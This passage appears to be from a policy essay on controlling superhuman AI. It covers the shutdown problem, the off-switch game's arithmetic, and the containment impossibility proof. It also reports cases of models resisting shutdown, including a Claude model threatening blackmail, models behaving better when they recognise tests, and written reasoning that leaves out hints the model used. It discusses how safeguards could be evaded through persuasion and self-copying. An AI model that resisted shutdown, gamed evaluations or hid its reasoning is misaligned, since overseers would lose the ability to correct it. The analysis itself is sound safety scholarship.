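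LeCun's point about evolution does not rebut Russell's argument, because Russell's robot has no survival drive. LeCun's point about finished tasks is better, and is a good reason to give AI systems short jobs with a clear end. But governments want superhuman AI partly for jobs that never end, such as defending a network or staying ahead of a rival. As for safeguards in the objective, Rendall and colleagues point out that developers train AI systems by rewarding their behaviour, largely without knowing why the systems behave that way. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards.

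The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He notes that a system may have many goals. Staying on might help it fetch coffee but conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want. A catastrophe would also badly set back most goals that involve people. To show that a system would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, sceptics have to assume that it cares little about human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh that concern. Thorstad thinks they should defend that assumption.

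His logic is right, but an official deciding whether to allow a project also has to make an assumption. If nobody can check what a system values, the official cannot count on it valuing the right things.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has stated the argument mathematically. He considers an agent that can affect how likely someone is to press its shutdown button, and he assumes that its preferences meet six conditions, most of them standard consistency requirements. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

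One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this condition. He also distinguishes what an agent wants in general from what it wants once it is asked to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told. A system might similarly prefer to finish its work unless its overseers ask it to stop.

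Thornley has proposed a different solution, an agent with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Thorstad warns that technical solutions of this kind make a system considerably less capable. If so, a state in a race would be tempted to leave them out.

Experiments give some support to each side. In a 2025 test with fictional emails, one of Anthropic's Claude 4 models threatened to expose a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. In a larger study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructions to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown had priority over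 everything else brought Grok 4 down to 2%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the result. That seems likely, because the models were told to finish a task and given no indication that stopping mattered. It is still uncomfortable that the behaviour was strongest in the most capable models and that obedience depended on the wording. Neither experiment shows what a system would do if it could cause a catastrophe.

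### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues have also looked for conditions under which a machine would have an incentive to keep its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a plan and a human who can switch it off. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, tell her the plan and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. Its goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are.

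Suppose the human always chooses correctly, letting the robot continue when its plan is good for her and switching it off when the plan is bad. Waiting for her decision then gives the robot all the benefits of its good plans and none of the harm of its bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan might be either good or bad.

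But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that if a self-driving car were taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

A simple example shows how much human error a machine would tolerate. Suppose it thinks its plan is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that humans misjudge the plan with probability e, whether it is good or bad. Acting at once is worth

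10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If the machine waits, humans approve a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

When p is at least one half, waiting is the better choice only while e is below 1 − p.

| Machine's confidence in its plan (p) | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if humans err 20% of the time | Error rate below which it waits |
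|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 7.9 | 1% |

Since 1 − p is the machine's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, it waits only if it thinks humans make fewer mistakes than it does. A machine that judges better than its overseers, and knows this, will ignore them. It will even be right to do so by the standards of the people it serves, because more of its plans will turn out well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites related work by Smitha Milli and others, who found that a machine that understands what people want well can serve them better than one that follows every order.

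Overseers cannot tell a machine whose confidence is justified from one that is overconfident. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad plan −10, and a blocked plan 0. A machine is 95% sure that each of its plans is good, but only 60% of them are, and its overseers misjudge 10% of plans. The machine expects 9 from acting on its own and 8.5 from waiting for approval, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 5 for waiting.

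A machine has more reason to wait for human approval when a bad plan would do more harm. With a bad plan worth −10, a machine that was 99.9% sure of its plan would wait only if humans erred less than 0.1% of the time. If a bad plan were worth −1,000 instead, it would wait as long as humans erred less than about 9% of the time. A machine that shared our aims would therefore be most willing to ask permission when a mistake could be catastrophic.

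Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtain a more general result for a machine whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²S − |μ|C,

where S measures how sharply the human's chance of approving the plan rises with its true value, and C is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is best when Δ is positive. As the machine learns what people want, σ² shrinks, and the reason to consult them shrinks with it.

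Designers could keep a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

Later papers have tested the result under other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any pattern of beliefs and human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine with fallible overseers leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain what they want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows the human and the machine to know different things, and finds that the machine may then do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the human reasons perfectly. A superhuman system would normally know a great deal that its overseers did not.

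The off-switch game assumes a machine that shares human aims. If the machine's aims differ from ours, it learns nothing from a human's decision to switch it off about whether its plan serves those aims. The switch is only an obstacle, and a rational machine will avoid being switched off if it can. The game shows how a well-meaning machine might stay under control, but it offers no protection against a machine with other goals.

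### What the containment proof rules out

Some researchers have argued that no safeguard could ever be certain to work. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base their proof on Turing's most famous result. In 1936 he showed that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The proof goes as follows:

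1. Suppose that somebody had written a checker that could examine any program and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether T stops.
4. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

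Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. On that assumption, no procedure could always predict correctly whether it would do harm. They add that, by similar reasoning, no general procedure could determine from a program's code whether the program was superintelligent.

The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if its overseers can block it whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. A government that refused to run any such machine would block every harmful one, and would fail to meet the definition only because it also blocked the harmless ones. Similarly, an inspector who rejects every system she cannot prove safe will turn down some safe systems, but she never has to accept a harmful one.

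The proof also concerns arbitrary programs, while a government has to judge a particular one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge explains the difference in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers predict what particular programs will do every day, and they could in principle build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes building AI systems only from parts already proved safe and requiring every run to end after a finite number of steps.

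In the original paper, Alfonseca and colleagues discussed busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them. In 2021 mathematicians had still not settled about 40 candidates with five internal states, but three years later an online collaboration settled them all. People can answer hard questions about particular programs without a general method, but this one took decades, and the programs were far smaller than any modern AI.

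Nobody can currently build a leading AI model out of proven parts, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions an engineer wrote. CSER accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any guarantee of safety, and that nothing terrible has happened. The proof is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who promises certainty, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

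### Models that recognise tests

Without a proof, overseers have to rely on testing a model and watching it work. A test is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. By 2025, developers were reporting that their models could often tell when they were being tested.

In September of that year, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, the model had remarked that it might be in a test. The same month, OpenAI and the British testing organisation Apollo Research described an attempt to train models not to break rules secretly. The training cut the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

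By February 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was interfering with the tests themselves. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no serious misconduct in preliminary work. But the model mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's aims without substantial further experiments. Rendall and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra from later that year, write that the most advanced systems can frequently recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

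Many tests are obviously artificial, and a model may have read about similar ones, so recognising a test is not in itself evidence of a plot. But whatever the reason, a good result means much less if the model recognised the test. An official who needs a clear warning before halting a valuable project may therefore never get one.

Overseers can also read a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their steps in ordinary language before they answer, so people may notice a bad intention before the model acts on it. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere called this a new but fragile opportunity. They warned that further training, or new designs that reason in numbers rather than words, could remove it.

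Models' written reasoning is already incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned using the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Apollo and OpenAI warned that oversight that relies on reading this reasoning gets less reliable as models stop reasoning in standard English.

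The evidence that models' reasoning is getting harder to read is weaker than the evidence on whether models recognize tests. It consists mostly of examples and warnings, without a measured trend over several years. But competition could easily make reasoning harder to read. If a model could work faster by reasoning in a form people cannot read, a developer that insisted on plain language would fall behind.

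### Reasons to think safeguards could hold

A superhuman system would still have limits. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon objects that if people may imagine AI having any power that physics allows, no safeguard will ever look adequate and there is nothing left to discuss. He asks instead what such a system could not do. It could not predict the result of a general's private coin toss, or reliably forecast events that depend on countless unmeasured details, such as whether two countries will be at war in a given year. Even its best ideas would depend on thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other.

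Overseers could use some of these limits, for example by inspecting a data centre at times chosen by coin toss. A system planning to escape might also have to succeed on its first attempt, without a rehearsal. Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power partly for the same reason.

Fearon's doubts about decisive advantage are less helpful here because they concern a state that uses AI against another state. A nuclear arsenal deters a government because the government has cities to lose, and an AI system that nobody controls may have nothing comparable to lose. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agency, and he does not know what could be done if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the officials who control nuclear weapons.

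Much therefore depends on how far a machine could influence the people around it. Rendall and colleagues think that a superintelligence might persuade humans to leave it plugged in. They cite *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Persuading a trained operator to disobey a standing order is much harder than persuading a stranger to donate, and a government could also require several people to agree before anyone restored the power. But operators do not act alone, and if a system were earning billions or winning a war, powerful people would need little persuasion to support keeping it on.

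Rendall and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself over the internet, as computer viruses do. This is less certain than they suggest. A virus can run on any laptop, but the largest AI models need expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so for now a copy could run in few places. That protection will weaken if better methods reduce the hardware a capable system needs.

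Slow progress would help more than anything else. If each system were only slightly better than the last, the first ones to misbehave would probably be too weak to do lasting damage, and engineers could learn from them. The break-ins of 2026 were warnings of this kind, and the companies responded. Engineers could also use older systems they trust to help check newer ones.

But people would also come to depend on AI during those years. Switching off a system does little harm when it writes advertisements, but a great deal once it runs hospitals and the electricity grid. Rendall and colleagues add that a run of apparent successes could make governments complacent, as, in their view, decades without a nuclear war have done.

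The same paper compares people trying to control a superintelligence to gorillas trying to control humans. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because gorillas did not design humans, decide where they would live or have years to prepare for their arrival. People may have all these advantages over an AI system if they act before it exists.

AI researchers disagree about how likely the danger is. In the 2023 expert survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would appear by 2043.

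### An obedient system and its owner

If engineers solved all these problems and built a superintelligence that obeyed every order, including orders to stop, the machine would no longer pose a danger of its own. But nobody outside its chain of command could restrain the people giving the orders.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their decisions. The Soviet hardliners' coup attempt of August 1991 collapsed after members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. A government with obedient machines would not face such refusals. Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which warns that a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI project could create an AI workforce loyal to one person, perhaps with control of robots and drones. Fearon writes that if AI really had godlike powers, nobody could trust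 even their own government with it.

A perfect off switch would not solve this problem, because the ruler would control it. Kennedy's locks on nuclear weapons similarly kept everyone except the president from using the bomb.

Engineers could instead build a system that refuses unlawful orders. But a system that can refuse a president's order to arrest his opponents might also refuse his order to shut down, if it judged that order wrong. Designers could try to make it refuse harmful tasks but always accept a command to stop. A ruler could then switch off an inconvenient system and build a more compliant one. A state could also divide control by requiring a court or legislature to approve certain uses and allowing it to order a halt. This would protect citizens only if that body knew the system existed.

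Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Rival states would therefore still have a motive to sabotage even a perfectly obedient AI.

### The time before and the time after

Safeguards differ in when they act, and the ones that act early do not have to outwit a superintelligence.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
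| Refusing to build, alone or by agreement | Before a superhuman system exists | A rival or hidden project that carries on |
| Limits on chips and training | Before | Undeclared sites and better algorithms |
| Sabotage of a rival's project | Before | Spare data centres, or fear of retaliation |
| Tests on weaker models | Before | Models that recognise tests |
| Reading a system's reasoning | Before and after | Reasoning that people cannot read or follow |
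| Restricted network access and a way to cut the power | Mostly after | Persuaded operators, or copies elsewhere |
| A system built to accept shutdown | After | Aims that differ from those its designers intended |

Governments and engineers have to prepare safeguards before a superhuman system starts running, including those that would act only afterwards. Once it is running, it may be too late to find out that the operators have no authority to cut the power, or that training gave the system the wrong aims.

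A race shortens the time between the first AI system that alarms officials and one they could not control. Suppose the two are five doublings apart, measured by the length of the tasks AI can finish. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, one doubling every 3.6 months, officials would have 18 months. If a race cut the doubling time by a third, they would have a year. Nobody knows whether five is the right number. But some of the equipment for checking a treaty is still months or years away, so losing six months could easily determine which safeguards were ready.

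Competition also makes the remaining time less useful. Rendall and colleagues expect it to draw money and researchers away from safety work, and to prevent the United States and China from collaborating on it. The decision to go ahead may fall to whoever is least cautious. If five projects each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would build it.

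Overseers may not be able to tell when an AI system is becoming strong enough to resist them. Rendall and colleagues describe a kind of security dilemma between people and machines, in which people fear that an AI system will become more powerful than they are and the system expects them to shut it down. A system too weak to resist would have good reason to behave well until it was stronger, so its overseers might see fewer warnings as the danger grew.

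A moratorium would give researchers more time, but they might not be able to use all of it. Some questions about how to control a very capable system may be impossible to answer without building one nearly as capable, which a strict moratorium would forbid. A looser one would allow these experiments but bring every participant closer to the system they had agreed not to build.
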